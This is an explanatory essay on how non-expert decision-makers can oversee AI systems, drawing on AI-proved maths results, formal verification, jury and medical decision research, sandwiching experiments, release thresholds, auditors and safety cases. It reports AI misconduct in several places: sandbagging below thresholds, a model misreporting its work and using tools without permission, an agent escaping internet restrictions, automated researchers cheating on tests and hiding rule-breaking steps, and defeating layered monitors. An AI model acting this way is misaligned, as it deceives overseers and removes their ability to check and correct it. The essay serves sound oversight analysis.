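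The researchers prove that an honest debater can win this version of debate without far more computing power than its opponent. Their proof assumes that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion, but in long arguments they often do. If errors are independent, raising the chance that each step is right from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that a 100-step argument is right from about 37% to 90%, and few people could say which of the two per-step figures is correct.

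### When a computer checks every step

In formal verification, someone writes a proof in a formal language and a program checks that each step follows from the rules, so nobody has to choose which steps to check. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

Mathematicians began having computers check proofs partly because human checking was failing. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify the whole proof. Hales then set out to have a computer check it.

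Anyone who relies on such a check has to trust the program that does it. Lean's essential part is a small piece of code called the kernel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written its kernel in several languages and a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. Checks by these versions are therefore much closer to independent than checks by three copies of an AI model.

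### The Navier–Stokes proof

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a fluid flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations and starts out smooth must stay smooth, or can reach infinite speed somewhere, which mathematicians call blow-up. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved that blow-up can happen. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and that another AI model took 17 more hours to write the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

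OpenAI also published a 166-page manuscript, but mathematicians struggled to learn from it. Two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the manuscript didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. These experts were accepting a claim in their own field without understanding why it was true. Few mathematicians thought the result was wrong, because the Lean code had compiled, which meant that Lean had verified every step.

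Tao calls the work that remains "proof digestion", turning a correct proof into ideas that people can explain, connect to other knowledge and use again. A mathematician who finds a proof by hand does much of this along the way. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* describes his view that AI proofs come without the side effects of that process, including the expertise people gain and the instructive dead ends they record. He has suggested that AI could build libraries of rough proofs for humans to refine.

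Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since set out to write a readable version of the construction. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) explains the first half, and *Part II* (2026), which followed in November, explains the rest.

They describe a swirling flow that speeds up as it shrinks towards a point. On its own this flow doesn't satisfy the equations, because sustaining it would take a push that grows without limit. The proof supplies the push by adding rapid ripples, whose average effect carries momentum to where it is needed to sustain the flow. The flow strengthens each ripple before the fluid's internal friction damps it, which confines the ripple to a small region and a short time. Further corrections remove the remaining errors until only a smooth outside force is left. The highest speed in the fluid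 grows at least slightly faster than one divided by the square root of the time remaining.

Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but they introduced a simpler model to explain the innermost part of the flow. In the second paper, they left out some intermediate steps of OpenAI's proof and showed that, in a simplified case, one of its conditions matches a known test for when a swirling column of fluid becomes unstable. The two papers make the proof easier to follow but also much longer, at more than 280 pages. They are written for specialists, and a non-expert could follow the outline above but not check any of it.

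### What Lean doesn't check

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement matches what they meant. If it doesn't, a correct proof can be worthless. For example, no number is both even and odd, so if someone accidentally adds that condition, Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about the numbers that meet it.

*AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematics into Lean, tells its AI to match each clause of the original theorem to the part of the formal statement that expresses it. The AI must then check whether the formal statement contains anything the original does not, a step that people tend to skip, according to the instructions. Eight days after the AI started on the algebra paper, nearly all of the paper was in Lean, but a comparison with the manuscript showed that two parts of the main theorem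 still relied on assumptions that the original did not make.

This job is much smaller than checking the proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites an analysis of another set of AI-written results, in which the statements people had to check were a small fraction of what the computer had verified. But it takes an expert, and a non-expert can misread even a correct statement. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) summarises what OpenAI claims: a fluid that starts at rest can blow up if a suitable smooth force acts on it. Two of the four alternatives in the official description of the prize problem allow such a force, and OpenAI claimed those two, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). The proof doesn't answer whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force, but someone who read only that AI had solved Navier–Stokes could easily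 believe that it does.

A further problem is that OpenAI's manuscript and its Lean code don't give the same proof, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in October in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one place, the manuscript bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function (measures of how fast it changes), while the Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. In another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

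They show how this can happen with a school-level example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave an AI a faulty proof of this, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The AI instead used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. If success means only that Lean accepts the result, an AI has an incentive to repair or replace an argument instead of translating it.

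Bastounis and colleagues say only that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that OpenAI's manuscript is right, not that the manuscript is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore as secure as before, but anyone studying the manuscript has to judge its arguments in the usual way. Lei and Ren's work is useful evidence here because the two experts have worked through the written construction and rebuilt it.

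Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. The result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't rule out good translations of ordinary ones. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) proposes tracking the match separately for each definition, lemma and theorem in a paper, so readers can see which ones the Lean code covers.

The same gap could mislead a board. Even if an AI's recommendation passes every check, those checks give the board no reason to believe the explanation that came with it.

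### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a traditional paper. He also published a four-page note with the code.

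The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers on a copy of the proof, so that nothing malicious in the original files could interfere. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, although he also claims to have proved a more general version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

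In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had still not decided whether to award its prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying the rules come from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Maynard noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof, and Alpöge says he doesn't either.

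So the Riemann proof may be both the most thoroughly checked and the least understood of the famous AI proofs. In October, OpenAI said that its AI had also proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until they release it, outsiders can neither check nor understand the proof, and have only the kinds of evidence that Goldman described, such as the company's record and the committee's credentials.

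### Is it a solution if nobody understands it?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) deny that OpenAI has really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp, share and build on. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first having the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. Such a proof gives mathematicians an answer, but De Toffoli and Duede think that a solution must also be intelligible. They quote the Clay Institute, which says that proof matters because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding".

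They are just as critical of the opposite failure, an inspiring argument that never quite establishes its conclusion. A possible example appeared on the day of the Riemann announcement, when colleagues of Alessandro Maria Masullo revealed his 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. People can read it, but nobody has yet confirmed that it is correct.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, add that a proof traditionally gives a mathematician a reason to believe a result without taking anyone's word for it. In practice mathematicians trust each other all the time, but in principle any of them could check a proof alone. Nobody can do that with the 17 million lines of code in the Riemann proof. A mathematician who accepts it is relying on the people who wrote and ran the checkers, much as Hardwig's physicists relied on their co-authors.

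The opposing view is that the Clay problem was a question and OpenAI has answered it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved". An answer known to be correct can also be useful before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have published hundreds of works on what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. If the proof is correct, every theorem that assumed the hypothesis now holds without that assumption, even if nobody ever learns why it is true. Mathematicians have already relied for decades on a proof of the four-colour theorem that needed a computer to check many hundreds of cases.

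The disagreement is partly about the word "solution", and whether a certificate counts as one depends on what someone wants the proof for. De Toffoli and Duede are right that a certificate doesn't do for mathematics what an intelligible proof does. Tao made a related point in an October lecture, calling problem-solving only a means to broader ends. But someone who only needs to know whether the statement is true can act on the certificate today. The board member is in that position. If a computer could certify that the system was safe enough for the company's customers, she could vote on that basis and leave the understanding to others.

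### Why the board can't get a certificate like this

Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians have defined every term in the hypothesis exactly, and because its truth depends only on mathematics. Neither condition holds for the claim "This system is safe enough for our customers." No formal language has an agreed definition of harm, and whether harm occurs depends on who the customers are and what they will ask for, facts that no computer can derive from axioms.

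Formal verification works for some software. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000. The proof assumes that the hardware works and that the specification describes the right behavior. Engineers could write that specification because the program's job is to manage memory and messages. They can't write one for "never help an attacker" because the same explanation of a network flaw can help both an attacker and the person trying to fix it.

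*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes closing the gap with a mathematical model of the world, a formal description of acceptable outcomes, and a proof that, in the model, the AI's effects stay within that description. This could work where engineers already have good models, as in parts of aviation. For the board's system, somebody would have to model the behaviour of thousands of customers and the people who attack them. The proof would not cover anything the model left out. The explainer and the board would also have to mean the same things by the proof's terms, which is the ontology problem again.

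The board can still get proofs of narrower claims. If it chooses a limited release with tools switched off, engineers might be able to prove that the program running the AI never opens a connection to another computer. Such a proof would be a better guarantee than any explanation of why the AI is unlikely to try, but it wouldn't cover a customer who manually runs a program the AI wrote.

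## Whether partial understanding is enough for oversight decisions

No computer can certify that the AI system is safe enough for the company's customers, so the board member will have to vote with a partial understanding of it. The case that this is often good enough has four premises:

- The decision depends on only a few facts.
- An explainer can convey those facts to a non-expert.
- The non-expert can tell when the explanation has failed.
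- The company can correct a wrong decision before it does serious harm.

### What could be wrong with the premises

In the break-in test example, only two facts changed the vote: the system had no outside tools, and it behaved worse when it didn't seem to recognise a test. But someone who understood the whole report had to pick them out. An explainer that chooses the facts has already made much of the decision, and it may leave out a fault or an option that the board doesn't know to ask about. The board can regain some control by deciding which results will matter before anyone sees them, as it did when it set a limit of 3% on help with break-ins. This doesn't protect it from faults that the tests can't detect, so it also needs to vote for an option that would limit the damage from such faults.

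Even a few facts may be hard to convey if each depends on ideas the listener lacks. Sometimes she needs to know only the consequences, not the mechanism. A patient can decide on an operation without knowing how to perform it, because surgeons have watched what happened to thousands of earlier patients. But for a new AI system, understanding the mechanism may be the only way to predict the consequences.

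The weakest premise is that the decision-maker can tell when an explanation has failed. She often lacks the knowledge she would need to spot a mistake, and a false account can feel as clear as a true one. She can use the explanation to predict a result and look it up, or ask a rival expert to attack the explanation. But these checks work only where there is a result to look up or a rival who knows enough to find the mistake.

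Withdrawing an AI system doesn't recover data that an attacker has already stolen with its help, and a company can't correct harm it hasn't noticed. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents after it had happened. A board can make mistakes easier to correct by starting with a few customers, keeping the system's tools switched off and recording everything it does.

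The ability to correct mistakes after the vote can partly make up for not noticing them before it. In the earlier example, releasing a faulty system caused a loss of 100 and a needless delay caused a loss of 5. Suppose the company always notices faults quickly and withdraws the system, so that a faulty release causes a loss of only 10. Releasing every system without listening to anybody then has an expected loss of 1 per vote. Following the good explanation has the same expected loss, because in 100 votes it leads to 18 needless delays, with a total loss of 90, and one faulty release, with a loss of 10. The explanation therefore no longer reduces the expected loss, although it reduced it by 2.6 per vote when nobody could undo a bad release.

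That result depends on the company noticing every fault in time. If it notices only 90% of them, the expected loss per vote is 1.9 if the board releases every system and about 1.1 if it follows the explanation, so the explanation reduces the loss by about 0.8. If the company notices fewer than about 61%, a board without an explanation should return to holding back every system.

### Patients, jurors and citizens

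Non-experts already make technical decisions in medicine, courts and politics, and researchers have studied whether explanations help them.

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options for a treatment or screening test, gives the chances of benefit and harm, and helps patients work out what matters to them. The 2024 edition of the Cochrane review of these aids, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, combined 209 trials involving more than 107,000 people. Compared with patients who received usual care, those given an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge and were nearly twice as likely to estimate their risks accurately.

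In 21 of the trials, patients with an aid were also 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their own values. The 2017 edition found that somewhat fewer people chose major elective surgery after using an aid. Neither result shows that patients became healthier, and the aids made no clear difference to how much patients regretted their decisions.

This is the best evidence that a short explanation can improve a non-expert's decision, but the board's vote differs from a patient's choice. Patients know better than any doctor how much they hate the idea of surgery, and that is relevant to their decision. The board member's values matter too, since she has to weigh delay against harm, but most of what she lacks is knowledge of the system. The people who write a decision aid can also draw on trials of the treatment, and they are separate from the treatment they describe, whereas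 an AI that explains itself or a related system may have a reason to make that system look good.

Jurors are more like the board member because they have to settle a question of fact. Suppose a defendant's DNA profile matches a sample from a crime scene, and one person in a million has that profile. If ten million other people could have left the sample, about ten of them would match too. Without any other evidence, the chance that the sample came from the defendant is only about 1 in 11. People easily misread "one in a million would match" as "there is a one in a million chance that he is innocent". William Thompson and Edward Schumann named this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy in 1987. In 1996 the English Court of Appeal recommended a simpler explanation, in which the expert tells the jury how many people in the country are likely to match.

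Most jurors can follow evidence of this kind reasonably well. Valerie Hans and colleagues (2011) showed a videotaped mock trial about mitochondrial DNA to 480 people from a real jury pool. Overall, they understood the evidence moderately well, and those who had studied more mathematics and science understood it better, but some misunderstood the terms or drew the wrong conclusions.

Combining two numbers is harder. Suppose the chance of a coincidental match is one in a billion, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match 2% of the time. The chance of a false match is then almost exactly 2%, so the one in a billion hardly matters. Yet in experiments that Jonathan Koehler and colleagues published in 1995, mock jurors who heard both figures convicted more often than those who heard only the laboratory's error rate. A board could make the same mistake by giving too much weight to a system's failure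 rate of one in 10,000 safety tests when there is a 5% chance that the system recognised the tests and behaved better because of it.

Researchers find it hard to establish whether better explanations lead to better verdicts, because they rarely learn who was guilty. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reported in 1966 that judges agreed with the jury in about 78% of more than 3,500 American criminal trials. But the judges may also have been wrong, and most judges aren't scientists either.

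Courts don't rely on jurors' understanding alone. Opposing lawyers question each expert, the judge can exclude bad evidence, and a jury that isn't sure must acquit. Because of that last rule, jurors know what to do when they don't understand. A board could adopt a similar rule and refuse any release that the company hasn't shown to be safe, though this would cause more needless delays. A board with only one AI explainer would find it harder to reproduce the questioning by opposing lawyers.

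Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give a random sample of the public time to question experts and discuss a policy. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies asked samples of their customers to spend a weekend discussing how the state should meet its future demand for power. The share who said they would pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and participants knew more about the subject afterwards. Texas passed a renewable energy requirement in 1999 and later produced more wind power than any other state.

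The customers learned and changed their minds, but that doesn't show they judged the options well, because there was no correct answer to compare their views with. In 2004 a citizens' assembly of 160 people in British Columbia spent most of a year studying voting systems and recommended a new one. In a referendum, nearly 58% of voters supported it, short of the 60% it needed. The assembly's members clearly learned a difficult subject, but people still disagree about whether they made the right choice. Deliberative polls also rely on briefing material approved by people with opposing interests. A board could ask for the same if someone outside the company knew enough about the system to object.

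### Deciding with an AI's advice

Experiments with AI advice are closer to the board's situation because they include wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people either judge whether reviews were positive or answer law school entrance test questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice made them more accurate. Adding explanations didn't improve accuracy further, but made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

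Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed a reason in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023): an explanation helps people make better decisions than they or the AI would make alone mainly when it lets them verify the AI's answer. If an AI draws a path through a maze, anyone can see whether it hits a wall. If it only lists the words that made it call a review positive, the reader still has to judge the review herself. An explainer that tells the board member "the system is cautious" gives her nothing to check, but one that points her to the page with the 17 failures gives her evidence she can check.

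Later work supports this caution. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved a decision, and explanations made no significant difference. When the AI alone was more accurate than the person alone, the combination was usually less accurate than the AI.

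Those experiments don't show that the board should let the AI vote. They measured accuracy on questions with known answers, where the AI had nothing to gain from a particular outcome. The board keeps a human in the decision because the AI might be wrong in a way nobody has measured, or might not want what the company wants. A comparison with the AI's own accuracy doesn't address either risk.

A trial in *Nature Medicine* (2026) shows how much information can be lost when an AI system advises a non-expert. Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. The AI systems named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same systems named one in less than 35% of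 cases, and did no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some left out important symptoms, and some didn't pick the right condition from the AI's suggestions. The models were from 2024, and users of newer ones may get better questions. But the gap arose even though the systems could usually identify a relevant condition and there was no attempt to mislead anyone.

### Sandwiching

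Researchers want to test oversight methods before they have to depend on them. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, in which an AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts have to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts, who only grade the work at the end.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Non-experts answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. Some questions came from specialised school, university and professional exams, and the others were about a 5,000-word story that participants had only five minutes to consult. The researchers already had the correct answers, so they didn't need experts to grade the work.

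| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined answer, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The non-experts and the model did better together than either did alone, although the non-experts often couldn't directly tell whether the model was right. They managed this partly by questioning it cleverly. For the stories, one participant's most reliable method was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer and then find it in the text, which fits Fok and Weld's argument. On the exams, participants asked about each answer separately, restarted the conversation in between and looked for contradictions. They also asked for facts and definitions before the answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't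 influence them. The board member could use all of these methods with her explainer. Restarting the conversation would expose a careless mistake, but an explainer that is hiding something could give the same false answer each time.

The participants had advantages she doesn't. Bowman and colleagues showed them the right answer after each question, so they could find out which methods worked, and the model wasn't trying to deceive them. Each final group had only four participants, after the researchers left out one person from each who did better alone than the model did.

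The participants' overconfidence is the more worrying result. On the exam questions, the model's help raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, but they got only 75% right. When the four people's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. A board that released a system whenever it was that sure would be wrong about one time in five. Bowman and colleagues say their results aren't strong enough to justify using the method for high-stakes decisions.

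In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues divided programs written by an AI into smaller parts so that people could find and repair the mistakes. With this help, non-experts solved 33% more problems and did as well as experts without it. This is an easy case for oversight, though, because people can run a program to see whether it works. Zachary Kenton and colleagues replaced the non-expert with a weaker AI that judged debates between stronger ones. When the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, the judge clearly did better with debate than with no help, but results were mixed on other questions, including mathematics and logic.

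### How much each kind of decision demands

Non-experts therefore do best when they can look something up or try it out. Oversight decisions differ greatly in how often they allow this, and in how much harm a mistake does.

| Decision | What the decision-maker has to know | What she has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping after an incident | Something may have gone badly wrong | Why a short pause costs less than a possible disaster |
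| Applying a release threshold fixed in advance | The threshold and the test result | What the test could have missed |
| Choosing an auditor | Who pays the auditor, what it may see and publish, and what it has found before | How a competent auditor could still be biased |
| Approving a research plan | The aim, the limits on the work and the measure of success | How a good score could hide a bad result |
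| Accepting an argument that a system is safe | The main claims and the evidence for each | How the claims depend on each other and what could make them fail together |

Of all oversight decisions, stopping an activity requires the least understanding. Under rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). They don't have to work out what the AI was doing or why. If letting a real breach continue does 100 times as much harm as a needless pause, pausing is right whenever the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. A non-expert can apply that rule, but she depends on experts to build an alarm that goes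 off when it should.

Restarting a model is harder than stopping it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that behaved badly during limited internal use, in ways the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Someone who fully understood the original tests could still have approved the model. OpenAI found the problem because it had begun with limited use, which supports the premise that mistakes can be corrected in time, at least when a company limits initial use.

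### Thresholds and the shelved release

A decision-maker needs little technical understanding to apply a threshold that the company set in advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A system that reaches High must have sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. A director can ask which level the system reached and whether the safeguards are ready.

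But people who understood the subject had to choose the levels and design the tests. A threshold lets them do this earlier, when no release is waiting, so the director doesn't have to do it at the vote. She still has to ask whether the test result reflects what the model can do. The framework lists sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, as a risk for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations. A dangerous model that does this could score below the threshold.

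OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September shows that holding a system back can require little understanding of it. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. Astra was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

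The decision-makers knew these test results. To act on them, they had to understand what the tests measured and why it would matter to users, but they didn't need to know why training had made the model less honest. Waiting also had fairly few drawbacks, because the earlier model was already available and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. A retail director who learned the same facts could have reached the same decision.

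If the results had been good, she couldn't have approved the release so easily, because she would have had to ask whether the model had recognised the tests and what the tests had left out. The people who made the real decision were experts with full access to the model, so the case shows how much the decision required but not how well a non-expert would have done. It is also weak evidence of what the experts would have done if a competitor had been about to overtake them.

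OpenAI has since proposed using thresholds across the industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports the company's warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. One proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A director could see whether a model had crossed a perplexity limit, but would have to rely on experts to judge whether the limit was set correctly.

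### Choosing an auditor

If the board can't judge the evidence, it can choose someone who can. Choosing an auditor takes much less technical knowledge than doing the audit, and some of the facts the board needs are public.

Several such reviews now exist. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's AI systems acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, outside researchers examined OpenAI's evidence that a training mistake hadn't made its models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with the company.

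When an auditor agrees with a company, a non-expert can't tell from that alone whether the company was right or the auditor was too lenient. The agreement is more informative if the auditor has also reported things the company would rather not hear. In October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, as Singh reported. An auditor that depends on AI companies for access still has some reason to stay on good terms with them, so the board should ask whether the company could stop it from publishing. The board could also test an auditor by planting a known fault in an older system and checking whether the auditor finds it.

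A board member who chooses a good auditor still has to understand the auditor's findings. If the auditor reports that it found no vulnerabilities in two weeks, the board member has to know that this is a weaker claim than saying there are none.

### Approving research by AI systems

Someone who approves a research plan has to judge it before anyone knows the results. AI makes this harder by producing far more plans than people can read. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways to train smaller models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five copies worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours.

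Before each experiment, the AI had to write a short paper explaining its method in terms a person could follow. It couldn't change the paper after seeing the result. A second AI read the code and rejected the plan if the code broke the rules or differed materially from what the paper described. A separate program then tested the trained model, partly on questions the AI researchers never saw.

The methods worked on all ten problems. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The best AI methods also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison wasn't fair because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Giving the AI a human researcher's idea to start from didn't improve its results.

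Nobody needed to understand each plan before it ran. The people in charge knew the rules, the limits on computing and the final scores. They had to understand whether the tests measured the behaviour they cared about, and whether the AI could get a good score in some other way. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because benchmarks could show whether a method worked. They cite a warning that automated research is more dangerous where success depends on human judgement, because people may miss its mistakes.

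A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 records of the AI's work. In some, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data to imitate the test or hid a step that broke the rules. A director who read 30 records at random would have had about a 52% chance of seeing at least one of the 39, and might not have recognised it as cheating. She would have to rely on the monitor, which is another copy of the same model. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

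A non-expert could reasonably approve a plan like this one if the work stays in a closed environment, the tests are good, and someone competent checks for cheating. She would have much less evidence for judging a plan to find out whether a new model is hiding what it knows, because nobody has a trusted benchmark for that and she would have to judge the reasoning itself. Anthropic mentions a similar limit, that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to exist.

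### Accepting an argument that a system is safe

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 29 September, after an AI agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI published guidelines that apply the idea to frontier training.

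The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, so they were more a goal than a condition for continuing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

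OpenAI resumed this kind of training on 1 October, two days after publishing the guidelines. Its decision-makers knew how the agent had reached the internet, and they had cut off internet access for frontier training. They also needed to know whether any other way out remained, which successful tests alone can't settle. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported the new vulnerabilities they had found. This shows that experts can have good reasons to go ahead while their understanding of the system is incomplete. It doesn't prove that resuming was a mistake, since OpenAI relies on several kinds of protection and was deliberately searching for weaknesses.

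OpenAI argues that if one layer of protection fails, others will prevent or limit the harm. Suppose there are three layers, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets through. But if 5% of the time the AI has found a way to defeat all three at once, for example by taking over the computer the layers run on, about 51 in 1,000 get through. The board member could spend a day learning how each layer works without discovering that they can fail together, so she would learn more by asking what could cause that.

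A non-expert can reject a safety case by asking one good question that the company can't answer, even if she doesn't understand the rest of the argument. But if the company answers confidently, she may be unable to judge the answer, and she can't know which other questions she should have asked. Similarly, thezvi doubts that doing everything on OpenAI's list would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, however useful each item is.

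She can still vote for a release with limits. She only has to accept that the system can do little harm with tools switched off and a small number of customers, and that the company will notice if this turns out to be wrong. She doesn't have to accept that the system is safe in general. An independent engineer can test much of this directly. When the company later asks to remove the limits, she will have some months of records from real customers, though she can learn little from them about a system that behaves well only until the limits are gone.
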